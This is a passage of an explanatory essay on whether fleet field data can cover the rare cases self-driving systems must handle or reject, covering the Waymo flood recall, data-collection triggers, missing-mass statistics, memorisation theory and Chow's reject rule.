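# Can collecting more field data teach machine learning systems the rare cases they must handle or reject?

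## Rare cases, cases to reject, and how field data are gathered

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from written rules. For a driving system, these are mostly recordings of roads, together with what the driver did there or labels for what the cameras saw. Once the system is in use, its developers can record the new inputs it meets, add them to the training data and train it again. Records from real use, as opposed to a test track or a simulator, are called field data. The question is whether collecting more field data ever supplies enough rare cases that the system must handle correctly, and enough cases in which it should decline to decide.

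On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek and that nobody was hurt. Waymo had data from 170 million driverless miles and was providing over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Nearly all of those miles must have been on passable roads with ordinary junctions.

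The sensors worked, but the car responded wrongly to the water. According to the recall report, the defect is that the car "may slow but not stop". More pictures of water would not by themselves have corrected that response.

### Sampling and the long tail

A distribution describes everything that can occur and how often. For a taxi fleet, it would include the probability of a green light, a cyclist at dusk, or a mattress on the motorway. Statisticians usually assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one distribution that never changes. Much of learning theory rests on this assumption because it implies that past examples are representative of future ones.

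Rare events on the road can come in clusters. A storm may flood dozens of a city's streets in one evening, and then there may be no flood for a year. Power cuts can cluster too. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published by Waymo, reports that the company's strategy for outages had worked in smaller ones. Then a large outage hit San Francisco in December 2025. According to the trade site TaxiPoint, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with no working traffic lights in a day, but a surge of confirmation checks slowed their decisions and added to the jams.

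The long tail consists of many kinds of case that are individually rare but common when taken together. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of oddity, and each turns up on one trip in 100,000. About one trip in a hundred then contains something odd. A fleet making half a million trips a week would meet about 5,000 oddities, but only about five of each kind. Real tails are less even, with some kinds occurring every hour and others once in ten years. Long-tail cases can also be ordinary things. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) puts roadworks in the tail because fleets with the right instruments are expensive and drive in few cities, so their logs under-represent work zones.

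### Three reasons to reject an input

A case to reject is an input on which the system should abstain, stop or hand over instead of acting on its own prediction. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject, ambiguity and novelty. A third reason is that none of the available answers is right. It helps to treat the three separately because extra data have a different effect on each.

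The first difficulty is ambiguity. Two photographs of a road hidden by brown water can look alike even though the water is ankle-deep in one and deep enough to float a car in the other, and an expert who saw only the photographs could not tell them apart. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that more training data will not produce a more accurate model where the same features go with different outcomes, often because a feature is missing. Here the missing feature is depth, which a gauge could measure. Another million photographs would only give a more precise estimate of how often such water is deep, which helps in deciding when to refuse but does not show how deep the water is on a particular street. The survey also counts as ambiguity the errors of a model that is too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight line where the true boundary curves. An expert might find those cases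 easy, and the remedy is a richer model, which tends to need more data.

Of the reasons to reject an input, field data can do most about unfamiliarity, which the survey calls novelty. Models tend to extrapolate badly, so their predictions are suspect when an input is far from anything in the training data. Each accurately labeled flood that the fleet records makes the next flood a little less unfamiliar. But unfamiliar inputs will keep appearing. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes, including broken sensors, deliberate attempts to mislead the model, changes in the world since the data were recorded, and the fact that no training set contains every imaginable situation.

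More data also doesn't help when a system's possible outputs don't include a suitable one. A classifier that sorts road users into cars, cyclists and pedestrians will put a horse in one of those classes. Adding ten thousand pictures of horses changes nothing if the people labelling them must choose from the same three classes. Somebody must first add "horse", or at least "none of these". *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) does the latter by adding a symbol for rejection to the set of labels. In a moving machine, the outputs are actions, and a planner that could only drive on or drive on slowly would have no good option at a flooded road. It is unclear from the recall report whether there was a problem like this in San Antonio.

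For a machine such as a self-driving car, declining to continue is also an action, and it can be a bad one. A program that reads X-rays can leave a case to the radiologist, but a car that stops may be in the way. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars stopped at flooded streets in the city on 18 November 2026 and blocked intersections. Such a machine needs a tolerable way to refuse, such as turning round early or not setting out.

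### Selective classifiers, and two meanings of "coverage"

A selective classifier is a classifier paired with a rule that decides, for each input, whether to answer or abstain. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes it as a pair (f, g), where f gives the answer and g(x) is 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it abstains. A simple rule abstains if the probability that the classifier assigns to its most likely answer falls below a threshold. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

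Suppose ten inputs arrive, and the classifier would get three of them wrong if it had to answer them all. With a rule that ranks its confidence reasonably well, the figures might run like this:

| Rule | Answers | Wrong answers | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Reject the two least confident | 8 | 1 | 80% | 12.5% |
| Reject the five least confident | 5 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

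The selective risk depends on which inputs the rule rejects. If it had rejected two that the classifier would have got right, all three mistakes would remain among eight answers, and the selective risk would rise to 37.5%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two options for developers. They can hold the selective risk below a target and answer as many inputs as possible, or hold the acceptance rate above a target and make as few errors as possible.

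An average can also hide failures on the case that matters. If a system answers ten inputs, nine dry junctions and one flood, and errs only on the flood, its selective risk is 10% even though it failed on every flood in the sample.

Papers on selective classification use "coverage" to mean the share of inputs that a system answers, but papers on datasets use it to mean the extent to which the training data represent the cases that a system will meet. From here on, the first is called the "acceptance rate" and the second "data coverage". *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the second sense when it describes better coverage of critical scenarios, meaning that the recordings contain more of them. High data coverage does not imply a high acceptance rate. For example, a car whose training data included floods of every depth might still rightly refuse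 to enter any of them.

### The field-data loop

Engineers call the cycle of deploying, recording and retraining a data flywheel or data engine. Tesla's patent *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the cycle using tunnel exits as an example.

Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, puts the output of Tesla's fleet at 500 years of driving a day, most of it boring, so the cars have to select what to upload. Suppose the current driving network is poor at recognising tunnel exits. Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand images with and without tunnel exits and use them to train a small classifier, called a trigger. The trigger takes its input from an intermediate layer of the driving network. Because the network has already analysed the image to that point, the trigger needs little computing power. The engineers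 send it to the cars by wireless update without changing the driving software. When the trigger's score for a scene passes a threshold, the car uploads the images with data such as location, speed and steering angle. A limit such as one recording every 30 minutes can keep the volume down.

People then review and label the uploads, and engineers train a new network on the old and new data together, then test it. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes unit tests that the engineers update with each round of collection, followed by a period in "shadow mode", in which the new network runs silently in customers' cars. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) gives the rule that a new version replaces the old one only if it performs better when it is actually in control. The update then goes out to the fleet, and the cycle starts again.

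### Where the loop loses rare cases

A trigger for tunnel exits finds examples of that one case, and to build it, someone had to know already that tunnel exits were a problem and have some pictures of them. The newsletter Dynamically Typed once counted 221 hand-made triggers on Tesla's fleet, but there are more kinds of rare cases than that.

Some triggers don't depend on such a list. Tesla's cars also save a snapshot when an airbag goes off, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard*, and Reis and colleagues describe triggers that fire when observed behaviour differs from what the system expected. These can catch a case that nobody imagined, as long as something visibly goes wrong. A car that crosses a shallow flood unharmed sets off no airbag, and if a human driver would have crossed it too, there is no disagreement to record. Anomaly detectors can catch a wider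 range of cases because they flag whatever looks unlike the training data. But Reis and colleagues point out that a detector's definition of "normal" doesn't change until the next retraining. Until then, it can flag the hundredth recording of the same odd scene as if it were the first, and it keeps missing any case it wrongly treats as normal.

Labelling can also miss the cases a system should reject. *Physical AI* observes that data flywheels have worked best where success is easy to detect. A robot learning to grasp, for example, can sense whether it is holding the object. No sensor on a car reports that the system should have declined to handle a situation. Carmakers usually use the human driver's behaviour as a substitute, but Mobileye's *Driving the long tail* points out that there are many valid ways to drive through a situation and the data show only one. A recording of a person driving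 includes stops and detours, but it does not mark when a machine should have stopped relying on its own output.

Rejecting a case also prevents a system from observing how it would have turned out. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. This is called the selective labels problem. A bank that retrains only on accepted applicants uses data filtered by its own past decisions, and may keep refusing good borrowers without discovering the mistake.

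Similarly, when a driver overrides a car, the company learns what the driver did, which is useful, but not what would have happened if the car had continued. One Tesla user interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." Simulation can fill part of the gap. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company's engineers start from the recorded scene and simulate the few seconds after the takeover as if nobody had intervened. This seems a reasonable way to predict the result of a missed turn, but it would be a poor way to predict what happens to a car in moving water unless the simulator also modelled the water.

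The same loss occurs across a whole fleet. Waymo's interim remedy after San Antonio was to avoid driving at times and in places where flooding was more likely. In November 2026 it suspended its Bay Area service before a forecast storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Both decisions were sensible, but they also mean that Waymo's cars record fewer flooded roads.

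### The views at issue

Some think volume is enough, because a large enough fleet meets everything often enough. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) reports that Tesla is aiming for ten billion miles as its threshold for safe unsupervised driving. OpenDriveLab, which develops training methods for driving models, holds that composition matters more than volume, since more ordinary driving only dilutes the dangerous moments. Others think some cases need a separate means of rejection, whatever data is collected. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes one, an independent onboard check that can block a path proposed by the main driving system.

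## The mathematics of unseen and seldom-seen cases

A fleet can record only the events it encounters, so we first need to know how long a rare event can go unseen. Suppose a kind of event occurs independently with probability p on each mile. Each mile has a 1 − p chance of passing without the event, so the chance of n such miles in a row is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is very nearly e^(−np).

If an event happens once in a million miles on average, the chance of not seeing it is 37% in the first million miles, 13.5% in the first two million, and 5% in the first three million.

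Statisticians use that 5% in reverse, as the rule of three. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without encountering some event. If the event's true rate were above 3/n per mile, the fleet would have had at least a 95% chance of encountering it, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. (The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded.) For an event that never happened in Waymo's 170 million driverless miles, the bound is about once in 57 million miles. By the same arithmetic, it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that a fleet seldom kills anyone.

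Since floods and power cuts come in clusters, real miles are not i.i.d. A fleet can drive many miles in a dry year without meeting a flood, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound on the flood rate that is much too low for the following winter.

### Ten thousand kinds of rare event

Suppose the long tail contains 10,000 kinds of event, each occurring once in ten billion miles on average. Together they produce one rare event per million miles. After the fleet has driven ten billion miles, Tesla's reported threshold, each kind has a 37% chance of not having occurred. About 3,700 kinds therefore remain unseen, and the fleet will still encounter an event of an unseen kind every 2.7 million miles on average.

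| Miles driven | Kinds never met | Average distance between events of an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3,679 | 2.7 million miles |
| 20 billion | 1,353 | 7.4 million miles |
| 30 billion | 498 | 20 million miles |
| 50 billion | 67 | 148 million miles |

After ten billion miles, a fleet that drives ten million miles a week would still meet a new kind of case about every two days. It would also have few examples of the kinds it had already met, since only about 37 of the 10,000 would have turned up five times or more.

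The later rows improve quickly because the example has a fixed number of kinds, all equally rare. With a longer tail, the fleet would find the more common kinds first and then wait longer and longer for the rarer ones.

The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. In the example it is 3,679 times one in ten billion, or one in 2.7 million per mile. In general, the expected missing mass is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's probability p multiplied by (1 − p)^n, the chance that a sample of size n missed it. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) show in *The Missing Mass Problem* that one kind's contribution is largest when p is about 1/n. Much more common kinds have almost certainly appeared already, and much rarer ones each add little.

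They also work out the worst case for a fixed number of kinds. When the sample size n is comfortably larger than the number of kinds, the most risk stays unseen if one kind is common and all the others are equally rare, each with a probability of about 1/n. The example nearly fits this pattern, with the ordinary mile as the common kind. So if there were only 10,000 kinds of oddity, hardly any other set of frequencies could leave a fleet with more unseen risk after ten billion miles.

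Nobody knows the number of kinds, though, and it may have no useful limit. Even then, the expected missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but Berend and Kontorovich prove that it can shrink arbitrarily slowly. For any sequence that falls to zero, there is a distribution whose expected missing mass stays above that sequence at every sample size. We therefore can't conclude from sampling theory alone that a fleet will have seen nearly everything after some particular mileage, because that depends on the shape of the distribution's tail.

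### Estimating the missing mass

While working on the Enigma cipher, Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all kinds not yet seen. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of observations that are singletons, meaning that their kind has appeared exactly once.

Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events, and reviewers have sorted them into 400 kinds, of which 150 appeared only once. The estimated probability that the next unusual event will be of a kind not yet in the log is 150/1,000, or 15%.

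This works because each event in the log can be treated as a new observation and compared with the other 999. Its kind is absent from those 999 only if it appears once in the full log, which is true of 150 of the 1,000 events. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, note that the estimate's average is exactly the average missing mass for a sample with one fewer observation.

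The estimated missing mass depends on what the reviewers count as a kind. If they file floods separately by depth, time of day and type of road, there will be more singletons and the estimate will rise. For a driving system, it seems sensible to treat two cases as different kinds only if the ability to handle one wouldn't carry over to the other, but that is hard to judge from the recordings alone.

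Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for large n, the estimate's average squared error on the least favourable distribution is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. They also proved that every estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least 0.25/n, so there isn't much room for a better formula. In a sample of 1,000 odd events, 0.6/n corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a missing mass of 15% from one of 5%.

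The worst-case guarantee is too loose for a risk of one in a million. Suppose a developer has records of a million trips and wants to know whether unseen kinds of event occur on more than one trip in a million. The guarantee allows a typical error of about 0.0008, which is nearly 800 times that risk. Reducing the error to one in a million would take about 600 billion trips, and the estimate could still be wrong by as much as the risk itself. If the true missing mass is one in a million, a useless formula that always returns zero also has an absolute error of only one in a million. The developer needs a small relative error, meaning an error that is a small fraction of the true value.

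Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can achieve this for every distribution, however large the sample. Their proof starts with a list in which each kind is half as common as the one before. They split each of the rarer kinds into a pair, giving one member a quarter of the kind's probability and the other three quarters, and allow either member to be the larger. Suppose two distributions differ only in which member of one pair is larger. With a small but fixed probability, both produce the same sample, which includes one member of that pair but omits the other and everything rarer. The omitted member is the larger one under one distribution and the smaller one under the other, so the two missing masses differ in the ratio 7 to 5. An estimator depends only on the sample, so it gives the same answer for both distributions and must be wrong for at least one. Mossel and Ohannessian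 repeat the construction at ever larger sample sizes, so collecting more data never removes the difficulty.

The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds. The proof guarantees only that the relative error exceeds one part in 10,000 with a probability above one in 10,000, although Mossel and Ohannessian made little effort to improve these figures. The theorem also concerns all distributions at once. For heavy-tailed distributions, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) shows that the relative error of Good-Turing shrinks to zero. Mossel and Ohannessian state the condition as the expected number of singletons growing without limit as the sample grows.

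The accuracy of the Good-Turing estimate depends on the number of singletons, as the example with 10,000 kinds of event shows. After ten billion miles, the log contains about 3,700 singletons, and the estimate is typically within 2% or 3% of the true missing mass, even though that mass is below one in a million per mile. After a hundred billion miles, there would be four or five singletons and probably no unseen kinds left, so the estimate would be badly wrong in relative terms. It therefore becomes unreliable when new kinds have nearly stopped appearing, which is when a company would most like to say that it has seen enough.

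### Power-law tails

Calculating how fast the missing mass falls requires an assumption about the tail. A common choice is a power law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail.

After n observations, most kinds with a frequency above 1/n have appeared and most rarer ones have not. Ignoring constants, the dividing line falls where i^(−β) = 1/n, which is at rank n^(1/β). The missing mass is roughly the total frequency of all the later ranks. Adding up i^(−β) from rank k onwards gives something proportional to k^(1−β), and putting in k = n^(1/β) gives

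missing mass ∝ n^(−(β−1)/β).

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same exponent more carefully and checks it against simulated data. If β is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so four times as much data halves the missing mass. If β is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so halving the missing mass takes 32 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much.

A developer can estimate β from the log and use it to forecast what another year of collection would add. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, under a power law, the fraction of observed kinds that have been seen only once converges to 1/β. In the log of 1,000 odd events this fraction is 150/400, or 0.375, so β is about 2.7. Their formula for doubling a sample then predicts that the next 1,000 odd events will bring about 119 new kinds, and the missing mass should fall from 15% to just under 10%.

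Extending such a forecast very far would be rash. Hutter tried the theory on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words occur only once. The learning curve followed a power law reasonably well at first, then fell faster, because a finite text runs out of new words. For road data, the curve could instead end up above the power law, for instance if a city allows a new type of vehicle and so creates new kinds of cases.

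### What a single sighting can teach

So far, we have counted a kind of case as handled once it is in the log. This is literally true in Hutter's model, where the learner stores every example with its label, recalls the label when the same kind comes up again, and fails on any kind it hasn't seen. Its error rate is exactly the missing mass. Hutter describes the model as totally unrealistic as an account of deep learning, but it is a useful reference point because it shows how fast error falls if one example of each kind is always enough.

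Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asks whether a learner should learn from a single example. The traditional advice is to be wary, because an isolated example may be an outlier or a labelling mistake. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed close up, in leaves or against the sky. Some subpopulations will appear just once in a training set of n examples. Such an example may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which will matter in future, or from one so rare that it will hardly ever recur. The learner can't tell which, so if it ignores every single example of this kind to avoid the outliers, it also loses the useful ones.

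Feldman calls an example's label memorised if the model predicts it correctly after training on the full data but probably would not have done so without that example. The main theorem then puts a price on failing to fit singletons:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, with the frequency of the i-th kind proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. On a problem with ten equally common classes, where the best achievable error is about 15%, ignoring all the singletons would lower accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The 15% error comes mostly from the missing mass, because the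 Good-Turing estimate of that mass equals the share of singletons, 17%, and a blind guess among ten classes is wrong nine times in ten.

Experiments support this. Feldman cites work on differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the private models reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same models trained normally. The examples that private models get wrong tend to be atypical. In later experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the training data reduced accuracy significantly. They also found many pairs of unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model's success on the test image depended on having trained on the other.

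This is encouraging for a fleet operator, because even one recording of a strange event can be worth having. But the theory assumes that what the model learns from one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others, a condition Feldman calls coupling. Images that look alike probably satisfy it. It is less clear that a model that has memorised one flooded underpass will recognise a flooded car park. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far later theoretical results on memorising singletons extend to more typical datasets.

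Models might also do better than the theory predicts by combining what they have learned from separate cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. For instance, a self-driving car trained on one recording of a failed traffic light and one of a flooded junction might handle a flooded junction where the lights have failed. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses data generated by a hierarchy of hidden rules. Performance on such data depends on how many rules the learner has inferred, and accuracy can improve along an S-shaped curve instead of Hutter's power law. If road scenes have enough of this structure, the missing mass of whole scenes overstates the problem.

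A single sighting is much less useful for a case that the system should reject because it is ambiguous. Suppose one in ten brown puddles of a certain kind is too deep to cross. The first recording will probably show a car crossing safely, and a model that memorises it will learn to drive on. By the rule of three, it takes about 30 sightings to have a 95% chance of recording at least one bad outcome. If such puddles turn up once in ten million miles, 30 sightings take about 300 million miles, compared with ten million for one. If only one crossing in a thousand ends badly, it takes about 3,000 sightings. The fleet also has to observe the outcomes, which it can't do if its cars turn back.

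### Why training may need many sightings

A neural network uses the same parameters for every kind of case, rather than keeping a separate entry for each. Developers usually set these parameters by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training program takes one example or a small batch, calculates how the error on it changes with each parameter (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It then repeats the process with the next example or batch.

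Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that common examples can overwhelm rare ones. Each recording shows only one of several valid ways to drive, so training on it shifts even a model that has learned the correct probabilities in one direction or another. These shifts cancel out on average, but not exactly.

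They construct a problem to show the effect. Nine tenths of the examples are of one common type, labeled at random with one of two equally correct answers. The other tenth consists of many rare examples whose frequencies follow a power law, and each has the same label every time it appears. The inputs have d dimensions, and learning a rare example requires moving the network's parameters far enough in one particular direction.

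Over T training steps, an example with probability p appears about pT times and pushes the parameters the right way each time. The signal is therefore proportional to pT. The pushes from the common examples behave like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows as the square root of T. They are spread over d dimensions, so the part that falls along the one direction that matters is about √(T/d). Dividing signal by noise gives p√(Td). For this to reach 1, training needs about

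T = 1/(d p²) steps.

The example takes about 1/p steps to appear. If p is one in a million and d is 1,000, it should first appear within about a million steps. But the network needs about a billion steps to learn it, and by then the example will have appeared about 1,000 times.

With a power-law tail, the square in this formula halves the exponent that sets how fast the error falls. If the network has learned everything down to rank i, the remaining error is about i^(1−β), and the rarest example it has learned has a probability of about i^(−β). The number of steps needed to learn an example of probability p grows as 1/p², so the error falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). If it grew only as 1/p, the error would fall as T^(−(β−1)/β), as the missing mass does. For β = 1.25, the two exponents are 0.1 and 0.2.

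| Tail | What has to happen | Exponent | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | See each case once | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| β = 2 | Learn it by SGD, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue | 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| β = 1.25 | See each case once | 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| β = 1.25 | Learn it by SGD, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

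### How far the argument reaches

There are several reasons to doubt that the last row of the table describes real driving systems. If it did, waiting for ordinary fleet data to cover the rare cases would be hopeless.

One limit on the argument is that the bound exceeds the 1/p steps needed just to see a case only when p is below 1/d. For more common cases, seeing one is the bottleneck and the noise makes no difference. This limit is perhaps not very reassuring, because layers in large networks typically have thousands of dimensions, and many dangerous events are much rarer than one example in several thousand.

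A more serious objection is that the result covers only one training method on one artificial problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that a heavy tail combined with ambiguity creates information-theoretic limits, which would mean that the data don't contain enough information. Their own construction contradicts this, because each rare example always has the same label and a lookup table would learn it from one sighting. Hutter's analysis also suggests that the data aren't the limit, since adding noise to the labels adds an error term but leaves the power-law exponent for the tail unchanged. Hutter's learner keeps a separate tally for each kind of case, so noise in one tally can't affect another. The halved exponent comes from sharing parameters under SGD, and a different optimiser, network or training schedule might reduce the interference. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper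 networks would do even worse, but offer no experiment to show it.

The formula also counts training steps, not miles. Its p is the probability that an example comes up in training, which developers can change. Suppose they have recordings of the one-in-a-million case and show them to the network once in every thousand steps. With d = 1,000, the number of steps required falls from a billion to about a thousand. Replaying the same few recordings is less useful than having new ones, since the network may learn incidental details such as the colour of a particular van. Even so, the argument is much stronger against training on fleet data in their natural proportions than against collecting the data. Reweighting can't help with cases that no car has recorded, for which the missing mass is still the limit.

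Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells driving systems in competition with companies that rely on large fleets and end-to-end training, in which one network learns to go from camera images to driving decisions. In a companion post, Mobileye uses the argument to introduce Meteor, an in-house tool that looks for kinds of failure and gathers examples of them. It also acknowledges there that mining fleets for rare events is already a way to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Mobileye's commercial interest doesn't make the algebra wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite from outside their own construction.

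That evidence is the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite as showing that error falls with an exponent below 0.1, which would match their formula at β = 1.25. But the Chinchilla paper, published by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, fits the loss as a fixed floor plus one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with the amount of data. The floor represents the unpredictability of text, which no amount of data removes. The exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, and for data it is about 0.28. With an exponent of 0.1, a hundredfold reduction takes 10^20 times as much data, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate. With 0.28, it takes about 14 million times as much, which is still enormous but more than twelve orders of magnitude smaller.

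Even an exact match would not have shown much, because they chose β rather than measuring it. An exponent of 0.28 fits their formula if β is about 2.3, and the simpler account, in which one sighting is enough, if β is about 1.4. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to measure the tail of the data separately and then check which formula predicts the learning curve.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They consider a training problem in which only a small share ρ of the data is safety-critical. The other, ordinary examples have no effect on the gradient on average, but they vary and so add noise to the estimate. Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient, averaged over all the examples, with one in which the ordinary examples count as zero. Both have the same average, but under their assumptions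 the variance of the usual gradient is at least 1/ρ times as large. An earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), gives one in a million as a possible value of ρ, which would make the variance at least a million times as large.

Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which they define as the number of zeros in 1/ρ. An event ten times as rare therefore has a rarity one unit higher and a variance ten times as large, so the variance grows only in proportion to 1/ρ.

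The result has the same structure as the Mobileye argument. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to ρ. If the noise comes from all the data, the number of examples needed to distinguish that part from the noise is proportional to 1/ρ². If the developers remove the noise from ordinary examples, they need only about 1/ρ examples, which is roughly how many it takes to encounter the event once. Filtering can therefore remove the extra factor of 1/ρ, but it can't shorten the wait for the first recording. The triggers in a field-data loop are an attempt at this kind of filtering.

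The theorem depends on two assumptions that are most plausible at opposite ends of training. The first is that ordinary data contributes nothing to the gradient on average, which is plausible only once a network has mastered ordinary driving. The second is that the squared gradient is independent of whether an example is safety-critical, which Liu and Feng say holds mainly at the beginning, when the parameters are still random. They add that neither condition has to hold exactly. Still, if ordinary examples had only one right answer, their gradients would shrink as the network learned it, and most of the noise would disappear. Ambiguous examples, like those with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's coin-flip labels, keep producing noise even after the network has learned everything there is to know about them.

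Liu and Feng argue that the essential problem is the rarity of critical events, not the shape of the tail. This is right for learning one given kind of event, since only that kind's frequency enters the formulas. But the shape strongly affects the total risk from kinds that nobody has recorded, as the difference between β = 2 and β = 1.25 shows.

Filtering is harder in practice than in the theorem, because someone has to decide which data are critical. Liu and Feng warn in their earlier version that crashes alone are not enough. The network also needs near misses, so that it can learn how crashes were avoided, and a recording of a crash may begin with a long stretch that is irrelevant to the crash. They also report that existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000 to 1, while the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million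 to 1. The problem gets worse as a system improves, because a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from.

Liu and Feng propose making better use of rare data, building models that can reason about cases they have not seen, and making critical events less frequent, for example with roadside sensors that detect what is around a corner. Making a type of event less frequent can reduce the danger from it even if the car never learns to handle it.

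## Guarantees for abstaining when new inputs resemble the training data

A system that hasn't learned to handle a rare case can still be safe if it recognises that it should reject the case. Several theorems describe when a learner can guarantee this and how much data it needs. They assume i.i.d. sampling, so each new input comes from the same distribution as the data used to build or check the system.

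### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated machine reading of printed characters as a problem of minimising expected cost. The rule for rejecting that now carries Chow's name compares two costs for each input. Let r(x) be the probability that the system's best answer to input x is wrong. If a wrong answer costs E and a rejection costs R, then answering costs r(x) × E on average, and rejecting always costs R. It is therefore cheaper to reject when

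r(x) > R/E.

The total expected cost is an average over inputs, so making the cheaper choice on every input gives the lowest total.

Suppose a program reads X-rays, a radiologist charges $50 to read one instead, and a wrong answer costs $10,000 on average. The program should refer any X-ray on which its chance of error exceeds 50/10,000, or 0.5%. If it is 99% sure of its answer, answering costs $100 on average, so it should refer the X-ray. If it is 99.8% sure, answering costs $20 on average, so it should answer.

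*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the penalty for an error at 1 and for a rejection between 0 and 0.5. With those penalties, a system always rejects when its best answer is more likely to be wrong than right. For a car, the penalties would vary with the situation. Turning round before a flooded street wastes a few minutes, but stopping in a junction blocks traffic, so the car should tolerate more risk of error before it stops there.

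Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds. For example, raising the threshold from 1% to 2% might make the system answer another tenth of all inputs. Each of those inputs has between a 1% and a 2% chance of error, so together they add between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up these contributions gives the whole error rate, so a fleet could calculate it from unlabelled recordings if its values of r(x) were correct.

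Developers who can't put a number on the harm of a crash can set a target for the selective risk or the acceptance rate instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that each version of the problem can be solved by rejecting every input whose r(x) is above a single threshold. With a target for the selective risk, the threshold is usually higher than the target, because easy inputs bring the average risk down. If nine tenths of the accepted inputs have a 0.2% chance of error and the other tenth have an 8% chance, the average is just under 1%.

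But nobody knows the true r(x). *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes can then do better. The estimates are likely to be worst for rare cases. To be 95% sure that the program's error rate on some unusual kind of X-ray is below 0.5%, its developers would need to test it on about 600 X-rays of that kind and find no errors.

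### Answering only where the consistent classifiers agree

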